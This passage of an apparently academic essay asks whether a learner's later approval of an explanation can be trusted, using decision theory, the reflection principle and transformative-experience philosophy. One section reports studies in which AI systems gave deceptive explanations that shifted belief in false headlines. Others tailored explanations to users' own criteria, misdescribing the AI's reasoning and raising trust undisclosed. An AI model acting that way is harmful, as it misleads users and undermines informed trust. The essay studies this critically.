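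This is fairly direct evidence that teaching can change the standard people use, and in these cases the change seems to be an improvement. Someone who has learned what good listening involves can better judge how well she listened last year. An evaluator who insisted on the learners' earlier standard would have cancelled a workshop that apparently worked. A better standard can also make the learner harder to please. After T, Mara may feel less competent than before, because she now knows how many ways a trial can go wrong.

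But S could produce the same pattern. Mara might say that her ability to judge trials was a 3 before the lesson and is an 8 now, and she might accurately remember that she once gave herself a 6. The retrospective pretest makes the before and after ratings comparable by putting both on the learner's later scale, but it doesn't test whether that scale is any good. Howard's studies used outside measures to test this, but even those may have been less independent than they look. If the judges shared the teachers' idea of good helping, their ratings would show that the students had learned to help in that way, but not whether the clients were better off.

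*Back to the future* (2020) treats the existence of response shift as undisputed but notes that it doesn't always occur. People may also misremember how they used to be, or feel that they ought to report having learned something, which *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students* calls the good subject effect. Ratings made beforehand can be wrong for reasons other than an old standard, and Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) list lack of experience and the wish to present oneself well among the possible causes. The manager's gap of 4 is also hard to interpret, because it comes from subtracting a rating on her new scale from one on her old scale.

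Asking for a rating can itself affect later ratings. *Pretesting effects in retrospective pretest posttest designs* (1989) reports an experiment with 37 hospital employees. Rating themselves before a communication course clearly influenced how they rated themselves after it and how they rated their earlier selves. An explainer who asks for Mara's approval before the lesson may therefore change the approval she gives after it.

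### The feeling of having learned

A learner can also keep her standard and misjudge whether she has met it. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues randomly assigned college physics students to learn the same material either from a polished lecture or by working on problems in small groups. Those who worked on problems did better on a test but felt they had learned less.

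Deslauriers and colleagues think that students take ease as a sign of learning. A good lecture is easy to follow, so students feel they have learned the material, whereas getting stuck on problems feels like failing. A department that chose between these methods by asking students how much they had learned would have chosen the worse one. An explainer who relied on Mara's sense of progress might likewise prefer P to T, since P reads smoothly and T gives her work to do.

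Both groups of students presumably wanted to learn physics, and they misjudged how much they had learned. A test can correct that mistake if people agree on what it should contain, as physics teachers mostly do. But if the seller wrote the test, Mara might have to pick the best of ten trials by finding the largest effect, and after S she would get full marks.

### Explanations written by AI systems

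Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any claim, including a false one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured how such explanations affect beliefs about news headlines. In an online experiment, 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others saw the label followed by a reason. Each participant received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called a true headline false or a false one true.

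Deceptive labels without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation had a smaller but still substantial effect, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by 0.72. People who scored well on a test of resisting their intuitive first answer were no better protected. Those who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more inclined to believe a false headline when a deceptive explanation supported it.

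Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison wasn't in their registered plan, and it may not show that deception is more convincing in itself. Honest explanations often match what people already believe, which leaves less room for their ratings to change.

For false headlines, deceptive explanations worked less well, with belief 0.35 points lower, when the reason given wouldn't have supported the label even if it had been true. This suggests that at least some participants still checked whether the argument was valid. But a valid argument from false premises passes that check, much as the persuader's story about the entrepreneur passes the investor's test of fit.

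The researchers selected the best explanations from GPT-3, which is very old by now, so we can't tell from the results how a typical answer from a current system would do. They also measured ratings within a single session. A participant who came to believe a false headline had changed her mind about a fact, but she could have done so without changing her idea of what makes a headline credible.

An AI system can also make its explanation appeal to standards the user already has. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, had 167 participants make decisions without AI and used these to estimate what each of them paid attention to. Participants then made 50 decisions with advice from an AI. The advice itself was always the AI's real prediction. What varied was the explanation, which Yang and colleagues blended from the AI's criteria and the participant's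 own:

$$\text{criteria shown} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{AI's criteria} + \alpha \times \text{user's criteria}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the explanation reflected what the AI had used. At $\alpha = 1$ it reflected what the participant would have used, whether or not the AI had used it. Participants didn't know about the adjustment while making their decisions.

Participants made three kinds of prediction with the AI's advice. When predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, they agreed with the AI significantly more often once $\alpha$ reached 0.75. When predicting whether someone would want a second date, they agreed more often even at 0.25. When predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, they didn't agree significantly more often, but their trust and satisfaction rose, most noticeably from 0.75. So people can rate an AI more highly even when its advice hasn't improved and they are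 no more inclined to follow it.

In this experiment, the explanation appealed to the participant's existing standard without changing it. A participant who thinks education determines income reads that the AI looked mainly at education, and she approves by the same criteria she held before. Her approval is a poor guide because the explanation misdescribes how the AI reached its prediction. So confirming that a learner's standards haven't changed isn't enough to show that her later approval is trustworthy.

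Once participants learned about the adjustment, many objected. In the reoffending task, 71.8% found it unacceptable and 95.2% wanted it disclosed. Yang and colleagues report that people accepted inaccurate explanations more readily in the dating task but still generally expected to be told. Their approval therefore depended a good deal on a fact they couldn't have worked out from the explanations themselves.

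Neither experiment shows whether explanations given in good faith help people make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 320 participants. Half predicted whether people earned above a threshold, and half predicted whether school students would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only this prediction, and the other three also read an explanation in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Participants made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether they had been right.

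The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they did affect how often people followed the AI. The type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in reliance after setting aside differences between the two tasks (partial eta squared = 0.03). Only the neutral explanation produced a clearly significant increase in reliance compared with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people found them overdone.

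Marusich and colleagues also found that, without explanations, participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. With explanations, they followed it more in both cases, and much of the increase came from predictions that were wrong. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with 22% to 24% with either persuasive style, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. These analyses were exploratory, and the extreme style mixed persuasion with exaggeration, so the results are tentative.

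Even with immediate feedback on every decision, the explanations didn't give participants an advantage. Ratings given after a simulated outcome had worked well in the *RLHS* experiments, where a customer could see what she had bought. Here a participant learned that one prediction had been wrong, which is little evidence of whether she should trust the next explanation. Twenty decisions may also have been too few to learn from.

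The explanation people prefer can also be the one that teaches them more. Marusich and colleagues cite work by David Martens and others in which about nine in ten users found stories written by a language model more convincing than the technical output the stories were based on. The users' measured understanding of the underlying AI model also tended to improve greatly.

### Testing for a changed standard

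None of these three experiments shows that an AI system's explanation changed the standard by which people judge explanations. They measured revised beliefs, agreement, trust, reliance and accuracy. Howard's studies come closer, because after a course people rated their earlier selves differently while remembering their first rating. But they were rating their own skills, and nobody asked whether the course had changed what they would count as a good course.

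Researchers could look for such a change by extending the method of Yang and colleagues, who estimated each participant's criteria before the AI appeared. They could estimate the criteria again at the end, with new cases and no AI. If the explanations had stressed marital status, say, and participants now gave it more weight than before, the explanations had probably changed how they judge. Repeating the measurement a month later would show whether the change had lasted.

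Even then, a participant might give marital status more weight only because she now believes that it predicts income. One way to tell such a factual belief from a new standard is to show people evidence against the new criterion. Suppose Mara learns that most of the large effects approved under S shrank or vanished in repeat trials. If she drops S, she had only believed that large effects are a sign of a good drug. But if she answers that the repeat trials must have been bad because they found small effects, S has become her standard, and she is using it to reject the evidence against it.

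## When the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's beliefs

Suppose an explanation changes only Mara's factual beliefs. She wants the same things from a drug before and after hearing the explanation, and she means the same thing by "works". The later Mara has heard more, which gives the earlier Mara a reason to trust her beliefs. But the explainer chose what she heard, so the earlier Mara has to decide how far to trust beliefs she doesn't hold yet.

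In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, the reflection principle. Let $A$ be the claim that the drug works, $P_0$ Mara's probabilities before the explanation and $P_1$ her probabilities after it. The principle says that

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A) = x) = x$$

So if Mara supposes that tomorrow she will be 80% confident that the drug works, she should, on that supposition, give it an 80% chance of working. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) describes someone who follows the principle as treating her future self as an expert.

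Mara usually won't know what she is going to believe. She can still weight each possible later probability by her chance of ending up with it:

$$P_0(A) = \sum_x P_0(P_1(A)=x)\,P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=x) = \sum_x P_0(P_1(A)=x)\,x$$

The first step is ordinary probability theory, and the second applies the reflection principle. The right-hand side is the expected value of her probability tomorrow, so her probability today should equal that value. She can expect her probability to change, but the expected change must be zero. This is a problem for the reasoning behind the dogmatism paradox. If Mara refuses to hear the statistician because she expects him to lower her confidence on average, and she thinks he would do so for good reasons, she is already too confident.

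### Three explainers

Mara's confidence that the drug works is 0.5. An honest explainer is equally likely to leave her at 0.8 or 0.2, so her average later confidence is still 0.5. Her later confidence is accurate, so the drug works in 80% of the cases where she ends at 0.8 and in 20% of those where she ends at 0.2. A second explainer always leaves her at 0.8. He fails the test because she knows today that she will end at 0.8 but has no reason to be that confident yet.

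A third explainer tosses a coin to decide whether to talk her up to 0.95 or down to 0.05. Her later belief still averages 0.5, so he passes the test of averages. But he fails the full principle, because when she ends at 0.95 the drug is no more likely to work than it was before. To detect this failure, someone checking the explainer would have to look at how often the drugs worked, not just compare people's average beliefs before and after.

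To see how this makes her worse off, suppose taking the drug is worth 10 points to Mara if it works and −15 if it doesn't, because of the side effects, and not taking it is worth 0. At probability $p$ of working, the drug is worth $10p - 15(1-p) = 25p - 15$, so she should take it only if $p$ is above 0.6. Without an explanation, she wouldn't take it.

| Explainer | Later confidence | Average | Expected gain, by later Mara's beliefs | Expected gain, by earlier Mara's beliefs |
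|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pusher | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.4 | −1.25 |

With the honest explainer, she has a 50% chance of ending with a credence of 0.8, where taking the drug is worth 5, and a 50% chance of ending with a credence of 0.2, where she doesn't take it. The expected value is 2.5. With the coin-tosser, she has a 50% chance of thinking the drug is worth 8.75.

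The later Maras' estimates rank the honest explainer last, although the earlier Mara ranks him first. The two columns agree for him because her later confidence satisfies the reflection principle, so both selves calculate the same gain. For the other explainers, anything that makes her more confident raises the later estimates.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a note that seems to settle whether Mara should listen. Torsell (2024) traces its background in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is also correct relative to the evidence it uses. Good answered by proving that free evidence never lowers a rational person's expected utility, and raises it if the evidence might change what she does. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in the 1920s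 but left it unpublished, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof compares two ways of choosing an act $a$ when the evidence $e$ could turn out in several ways:

$$\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e)$$

On the left-hand side, Mara picks one act now, whatever the evidence would be. On the right-hand side, she waits and picks the best act for each piece of evidence. Waiting can't be worse, because she could still pick the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes in the United States, where choosing the best tax regime for each state separately does at least as well as imposing a single regime on all of them. With the honest explainer, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 2.5.

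The theorem is about what Mara should expect, so she could still be unlucky. The player with the two gambling machines was unlucky, but he may have been right to look.

Good's proof also assumes that Mara expects to update by conditioning, which means that on learning $e$ her new probability for $A$ becomes her old probability for $A$ given $e$. She must then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, so he would do better to skip the experiment.

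The evidence must also be free in every way that matters to her. It presumably wasn't free for most of the Germans who didn't want to know when their partner would die. Getting the evidence must also not spoil the options she is choosing between. In an Abbott and Costello film that Skyrms describes, Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, so if a free plot summary names the villain, she chooses the biography and enjoys it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel.

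According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), someone who holds a range of probabilities instead of exact ones, and judges each act by its lowest expected value, can be made worse off by free information, but only if she has to act on it. Mara's trouble with the pusher is similar, even though her probabilities are exact. If she could bind herself today to go without the drug whatever he said, he couldn't hurt her, but once he has convinced her, she will see no reason to hold back.

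Ahmed and Salow also describe a case in which a person learns only true things, conditions on them correctly and still does badly. She glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and sees where it points to within one position either way. If it points at 53, she learns that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even. Whenever the number is odd, she becomes 67% confident that it is even, and vice versa. If somebody offers her one bet on odd and another on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, she will buy the losing one every time she looks.

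Her confidence in "odd" averages 0.5 over all the positions, so the clock case passes the test of averages, as the coin-tosser's does. It fails the full principle even more badly than his, because the answer she later favors is always wrong. The case depends on the disputed view that someone can have perceptual evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. An explanation could plausibly leave a learner in a similar position, because people often can't say exactly what they learned from one.

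An explanation may not supply new evidence. Mara might follow an argument and realise that figures she already had point the other way. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds in such cases, without specifying what kind of event will change her beliefs, as long as she satisfies a suitable form of the reflection principle beforehand. For him, satisfying that condition is what it means for her to regard the coming change as a learning experience. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves the related result that a shift from one set of probabilities to several possible later ones can be represented as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them. So the question for the earlier Mara is whether she has reason to satisfy the principle with this explainer.

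### Later selves who should not be trusted

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find the unqualified reflection principle implausible. Two examples from 1991 show why. In David Christensen's, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take LSQ, then under the reflection principle you should be 99% confident now. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that someday you will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that you ate spaghetti one night in ten. You shouldn't lower your confidence that you are eating spaghetti to 10% while the plate is in front of you. Mara could have a more serious version of Talbott's problem if she remembered what the seller taught her but forgot that he taught it.

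Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. His original argument for the principle used bets. Suppose Mara thinks today that the drug has a 0.5 probability of working, and knows that the pusher will have raised her estimate to 0.8 by tomorrow. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the drug works, then sell it back to her tomorrow for 80 cents. She considers both trades fair when she makes them, but she loses 30 cents whether or not the drug works. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

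Briggs replies that a Dutch book sometimes shows only that someone has good reason to doubt herself, not that her beliefs are inconsistent. Mara's beliefs today are consistent, and they include the accurate belief that she will be too confident tomorrow. Raising her confidence to 0.8 today would save her the 30 cents, but it would make her too confident a day earlier.

Briggs therefore limits the principle. Mara should defer to a later self if she is certain that the later self will have updated as Mara's present conditional probabilities require, and that the evidence that self updated on will be true. With some idealising assumptions, such as perfect knowledge of one's own present beliefs, the limited principle follows from probability theory. LSQ violates the first condition if it makes people misjudge their evidence, and the second if it gives them false evidence.

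Hardly anyone is certain of either condition, so Briggs adds a version for people who have doubts:

$$P_0(A \mid P_1(A)=x) = x - D_x$$

Here $D_x$ is how far the earlier self expects $x$ to exceed what true evidence, properly used, would support. In an example Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he says heads, your credence in heads will be 1, but it should be $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, so $D_x$ is 0.05.

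The same calculation works for Mara if she doesn't know which explainer she has. Say she gives a 70% chance to the honest one and 30% to the pusher. If she ends at 0.8, the probability that the drug works is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3} = \frac{0.43}{0.65} \approx 0.66$$

So she should subtract about 0.14. If she ends at 0.2, she needn't correct anything, because the pusher never leaves anyone there. By her earlier beliefs, listening is worth $0.7 \times 2.5 - 0.3 \times 2.5 = 1$ point. With these payoffs, she should listen as long as she thinks the explainer is more likely to be the honest one than the pusher. Briggs's version is much more usable than the strict one because she doesn't need to be sure he is honest.

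The formula's weakness is that Mara can't get $D_x$ from it. As Briggs says, the formula is a consequence of probability theory and is useful in the way Bayes's theorem is. The best places for Mara to look for the 70% are the explainer's interests and his record.

$D_x$ is hardest to find when the explanation might change how she weighs evidence. Briggs imagines an agnostic deciding whether to enrol at William James University, where the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects studying there to make her 90% confident that God exists. If she thinks it will damage her judgment, she has no reason to defer to her later self. If she thinks it will make her sensitive to real evidence that she now misses, and that she'll still condition on it properly, she should defer, and be 90% confident on the supposition that she will end up that confident. If she suspects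 some of each, she should move part of the way toward 90% on that supposition. These answers are sensible, but they require her to judge the education before she has had it.

### Evidence chosen by the explainer

A seller can mislead Mara by showing her only genuine trials. Suppose each trial of a drug comes out favourable 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If someone shows her one trial picked at random, her probability that the drug works should become 0.8 if the result is favourable and 0.2 if it isn't. This person is the honest explainer from the table.

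Now suppose the seller has ten trials and shows her a favourable one if he has any. He almost certainly has one if the drug works, and has one with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, even if it doesn't. Mara will therefore see a favourable trial about 95% of the time. If she treats it like a trial picked at random, her confidence will rise to 0.8 each time she sees one, and her expected later confidence is 0.77. She will nearly always take the drug, with an average loss, by her earlier beliefs, of 1.7 points.

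Her mistake is about what her evidence is. She has learned that a seller with ten trials to choose from found a favourable one to show her, which is nearly as likely if the drug is useless. Allowing for that, her confidence should be

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.89} \approx 0.53$$

In the rare case where he shows her an unfavourable trial, she can infer that all ten were unfavourable, and her confidence should fall to about one in a million. Her expected later confidence is then 0.5 again. At a confidence of 0.53 she doesn't take the drug, so what the seller showed her has done her no harm and almost no good. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos (1989), who lists taking signals at face value among the reasons Good's theorem can fail, along with forgetfulness, wishful thinking and failures of imagination.

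To make the allowance, Mara needs to know how many trials the seller had. If he had only one, her confidence should be 0.8, and if he had three, it should be 0.67. If she doesn't know, she has to spread her confidence over the possible numbers. It would be better to ask to see all ten, or to ask someone else to pick one at random. Every explainer leaves things out, but that alone doesn't mislead her in this way. If a statistician shows her only the largest trial, she can safely take it at face value as long as he would have shown her the same trial whatever it had found.

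The same reasoning applies to interpretations. An investor who is told that only an entrepreneur's last three startups count should ask how many interpretations the persuader could have offered, and how well the best of them would have fit by chance.

### Concepts the earlier self lacks

All of these calculations assume that the earlier Mara has a probability that the drug works given each thing she might learn. But before she hears T, it has never occurred to her that patients might drop out of a trial, so she has no probability that the drug works given that a fifth of them did.

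Economists and philosophers call this kind of change awareness growth. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for it called reverse Bayesianism. Under this rule, the old possibilities become less probable to make room for the new one, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Suppose Mara thought the trial's large effect was due either to the drug or to luck, and gave each a probability of 0.5. T adds a third explanation, that the patients who felt worse had left the trial. If Mara gives this explanation 0.4, the other two fall to 0.3 each.

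The rule doesn't determine where the 0.4 should come from. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can change how probable the old ones are relative to each other. Once Mara thinks about dropouts, for example, she may realise that far fewer patients finished the trial than started it. Luck has more influence on the results of a small trial, so she should then consider luck a more probable explanation, relative to the drug, than she did before.

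She can still use the reflection principle, because it involves only the claim that the drug works and her later confidence in it, and she already understands both. She could ask how often drugs turned out to work when earlier pupils of the same teacher had ended up 80% confident in them. If the answer is about 80%, she has a reason to defer to her later self without knowing what the lesson contains. If she also knows that lessons on trials usually reveal some new way for a trial to mislead, then by the test of averages she should be less confident now, even before she can name one.

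But she can defer to her later self only on claims she can already understand. She can't defer on whether the researchers concealed the allocation sequence, for example, if she doesn't know what that means.

Lacking an experience is often less of an obstacle than lacking a concept. L. A. Paul argues that people who have never had a certain kind of experience can't properly imagine it, and so can't form rational preferences about it in the usual way. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, replies that they usually still know a great deal about it. For example, people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark even if it has never happened to them. They might turn out to enjoy it, but people make rational decisions under uncertainty all the time.

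Friedman also points out that decision theory describes how people should act on the preferences they have and mostly doesn't cover where those preferences came from. Good's theorem has the same limit, since it uses one set of utilities to evaluate the choices made before and after the evidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) therefore treats refining values as a separate problem from gathering evidence. If an explanation persuades Mara that a year free of side effects is worth more than two extra years of life, her 10 and her −15 may both change, and she can't work out which figures to use by averaging her later probabilities. She also can't apply the reflection principle to the 9 she gives S after hearing it, because a rating is not a probability that something is true.

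## When the explanation changes what the learner values

Suppose Mara's doctor describes what life on the drug is like, and she comes to think that a year free of side effects is worth more than two extra years of life. This could happen without the doctor correcting any of her beliefs. The earlier and later Mara could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to take the drug, and about whether the doctor did her a favour by explaining. More evidence about the drug wouldn't settle that disagreement.

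Most of the philosophy on this subject is about bigger changes, such as becoming a parent, which people usually choose for themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether the earlier self, the later self, or both together should decide.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of her book on transformative experience, L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They say that their lives now have a meaning they never had before, that they would never go back, and that they can't really explain it to a human. Paul argues that you can't rationally decide by comparing what each life would be like for you, because only vampires know what it is like to be a vampire. She also thinks it would be suspect to rely solely on your friends' enthusiasm, since they now have the preferences of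 vampires.

Paul challenges the usual rule for rational choice, which is to take the option with the highest expected value. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reviews the debate and finds three assumptions behind her argument. The first is that values and probabilities are real mental states that a person should consult when she deliberates. The second is that in big personal choices, a good part of an outcome's value lies in what it is like to live through it. The third is that a person has to discover this part by imagining herself in the outcome. She can't do that if she has never experienced anything of the kind, so she is missing one of the numbers she needs for the calculation. Many economists would reject the first assumption, because they treat preferences as whatever people's choices reveal. On their view, a new parent whose choices are consistent has done nothing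 irrational.

Paul also gives the example of someone who likes pineapple but has never tasted durian, a pungent Asian fruit. She can't choose between them for breakfast by asking which taste she prefers. Tasting durian would teach her something she couldn't learn any other way, which Paul calls an epistemic transformation. It wouldn't change the rest of her life, so she might as well toss a coin. A personal transformation changes someone's core preferences. Becoming a parent can be both kinds at once, and then the chooser doesn't know what her new life will be like or what she will want from it.

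Paul's solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. You can rationally go ahead if you do, or refuse if you don't.

According to Villiger, this proposal has found little favour. Paul thinks that the unknown value of living a new life could always outweigh the values a person does know about, such as the cost of a child. But it could presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Critics also ask whether the value of discovery depends on what the discovery feels like. If it does, nobody can know it beforehand. If it doesn't, it is one more known value of the sort that Paul considers insufficient. The proposal also doesn't help a person choose between two new lives, because either would be a discovery. This last objection matters most for Mara. A taste for discovery might put her off P, but it wouldn't help her choose between T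 and S, because both would show her a new way of looking at trials.

### What other people can tell the learner

Other people may be able to supply the missing number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a thought experiment by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa (2015) about a mystery box. Everyone who looks into the box has a good experience, though nobody can say what it is like. Looking seems rational. Elizabeth Harman (2015) argues that people often have more direct evidence. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, knows something about what parenthood is like.

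Paul replies that someone with Harman's kind of experience may already have gone through the transformation while looking after the sibling. So an experience can be transformative for one person and not for another. As for the box, Paul says that a person who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing based on what the experience would be like for her, and so isn't choosing authentically. This seems a demanding standard for authenticity, since most people would look in the box and feel that they had made up their own minds.

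Some evidence also suggests that Paul overstates the difficulty. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

Other people's reports help a learner only if those people are like her in the relevant ways. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that someone can't use a statistic about a group if she can't rule out belonging to an exceptional part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50%, because she might decline it.

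Mara has a worse problem, which larger samples won't fix. If she wants to know whether she would like durian, she can rely on a friend with similar tastes, because eating durian doesn't change what people like in food. Whether she can rely on reports about the mystery box depends on how the box works. It might contain a beautiful view, or it might change whoever looks in so that they are glad they looked, and the reports would be equally good either way. Explanation S is more like the box that changes people. If Mara surveyed people who had heard each explanation, and they reacted as she would, those who heard S would give it 9 and those who heard T would give it 8. She would then have the missing numbers, but each would come from people whose standard the explanation had changed.

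### Whether an explanation can be a transformative experience

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that an epistemic transformation teaches a person something she could not imagine without having the experience. Few explanations do that. An explanation consists mostly of words, and someone can tell the learner some of them in advance. "You will learn to check who got the drug and who dropped out" is a description of T that already teaches Mara part of T, whereas no description of durian gives anyone part of its taste. Mara's only problem before T is that nobody has mentioned dropouts to her yet.

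Some explanations do come closer to Paul's definition. Villiger quotes David Sobel, who wrote in 1994 that people can be vividly aware of the facts of a case and yet "dead to the import that we now find in them". Mara may have read a leaflet that lists exhaustion among the side effects. When the doctor tells her about a patient who was too tired to read to his grandchildren, she learns hardly any new facts about the drug, but she may come to care about exhaustion in a way she couldn't have imagined while reading the leaflet.

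An explanation can also change someone's core preferences even if she could have imagined it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists religious conversion and university education among the experiences that philosophers have called transformative, and explanations play a large part in both. The change may be gradual. In Paul's account of love, having coffee with someone new isn't transformative, and neither is having dinner with them after that, but decades later you have become a person you couldn't have imagined. A long series of explanations might work the same way, and there would be no single explanation that the earlier self should have refused.

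S changes Mara far less than this, affecting how she judges trials but not her loves or ambitions. So Paul's argument about missing values probably applies to only a small share of explanations. Paul's warning about the vampires' testimony applies to many more, because it holds whenever an explanation has changed the preferences of the people who recommend it.

### The Russian nobleman

Derek Parfit made the best-known case for the earlier self in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade as he gets older and richer, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist".

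There are good reasons to side with the young man. He understands his ideals and what is likely to undermine them. He expects to give them up because he will be comfortable, not because somebody will have shown him they were wrong. His wife made her promise to him, and if the middle-aged man is in some sense a different person, it isn't clear that he can release her from it. Mara could similarly ask a friend, before a lecture by the seller, not to drive her to the pharmacy afterwards, whatever she says.

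But the same promise would protect any ideals. A young landowner who despises his peasants, and fears that reading about their lives will soften him, could ask his wife for the same promise in the same words. The promise gives authority to whichever values came first, and Mara's friend would hold her back just as firmly after a lecture on T as after one on S. The young Russian can at least say what he wants to protect, while the earlier Mara has no view about dropouts to defend.

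The young man's claim that the older one will be someone else is also odd, because if it is true, he is giving away someone else's land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty about people who leave instructions for their care in case they develop dementia. If dementia turns someone into a different person, enforcing the instructions binds that new person to someone else's wishes.

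Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that on many theories of autonomy, a person loses autonomy when she can no longer choose an option she would have chosen. By that measure, the young Russian reduces his older self's autonomy. The Russian might still be autonomous over his life as a whole, if he has steered it in a way he would mostly endorse. Pettigrew doesn't say whether the older self's autonomy or autonomy over the whole life matters more when they conflict.

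### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew's own view is that neither self should simply overrule the other. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he treats a person as something like a group whose members are her selves at different times. Whichever self has to decide is acting for the whole group, so she should take the others' values into account. Let $u_{o,i}$ be how much self $i$ values outcome $o$ when $o$ is what happens, and let $w_{o,i}$ be the weight that self gets. The value of the outcome to the person who is deciding is

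$$U(o) = \sum_i w_{o,i}\,u_{o,i}, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i w_{o,i} = 1$$

If she isn't sure which outcome will follow, she averages these values using her current probabilities. Pettigrew sees no need to also average her beliefs over time, because a rational person's present beliefs already take into account what she knows about her past and future ones.

In his paper on nudges, Pettigrew tries this on two people who are thinking of adopting a child. One values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8, but if she adopts, she will value her life as a parent at 128. If she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self, adopting is worth

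$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38$$

and staying child-free is worth 12, so she should adopt. The other person values parenthood at 128 now and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at only 12, though he will still prefer it to being child-free, which he will then value at 8. Adopting is worth 99 to him and staying child-free is worth 120, so he should not adopt. This seems right, and a test that only asked whether he would prefer parenthood both before and after would have missed it.

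Mara has just two selves to weigh for each explanation. If her earlier self gets weight $a$ and her later self gets the rest, the explanations score

$$T: 5a + 8(1-a) = 8 - 3a$$

$$S: 5a + 9(1-a) = 9 - 4a$$

$$P: 6a + 6(1-a) = 6$$

| Weight on the earlier Mara | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

S scores highest if $a$ is below 0.75, and P scores highest if it is above. T always scores below S because Mara rates the two equally beforehand, but her rating of S after hearing S would be one point higher than her rating of T after hearing T. Mara would rate S at 2 after hearing T, but that rating doesn't count because the formula scores S using only ratings from the selves who would exist if she heard S.

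Pettigrew's revised test for nudges also allows S. It allows a nudge if the person's weighted values, both before and after the nudge, favour it over what she would otherwise have done. If Mara hears S, all her ratings of it are at least 5, so any weighted average of them is also at least 5, while silence scores 4.

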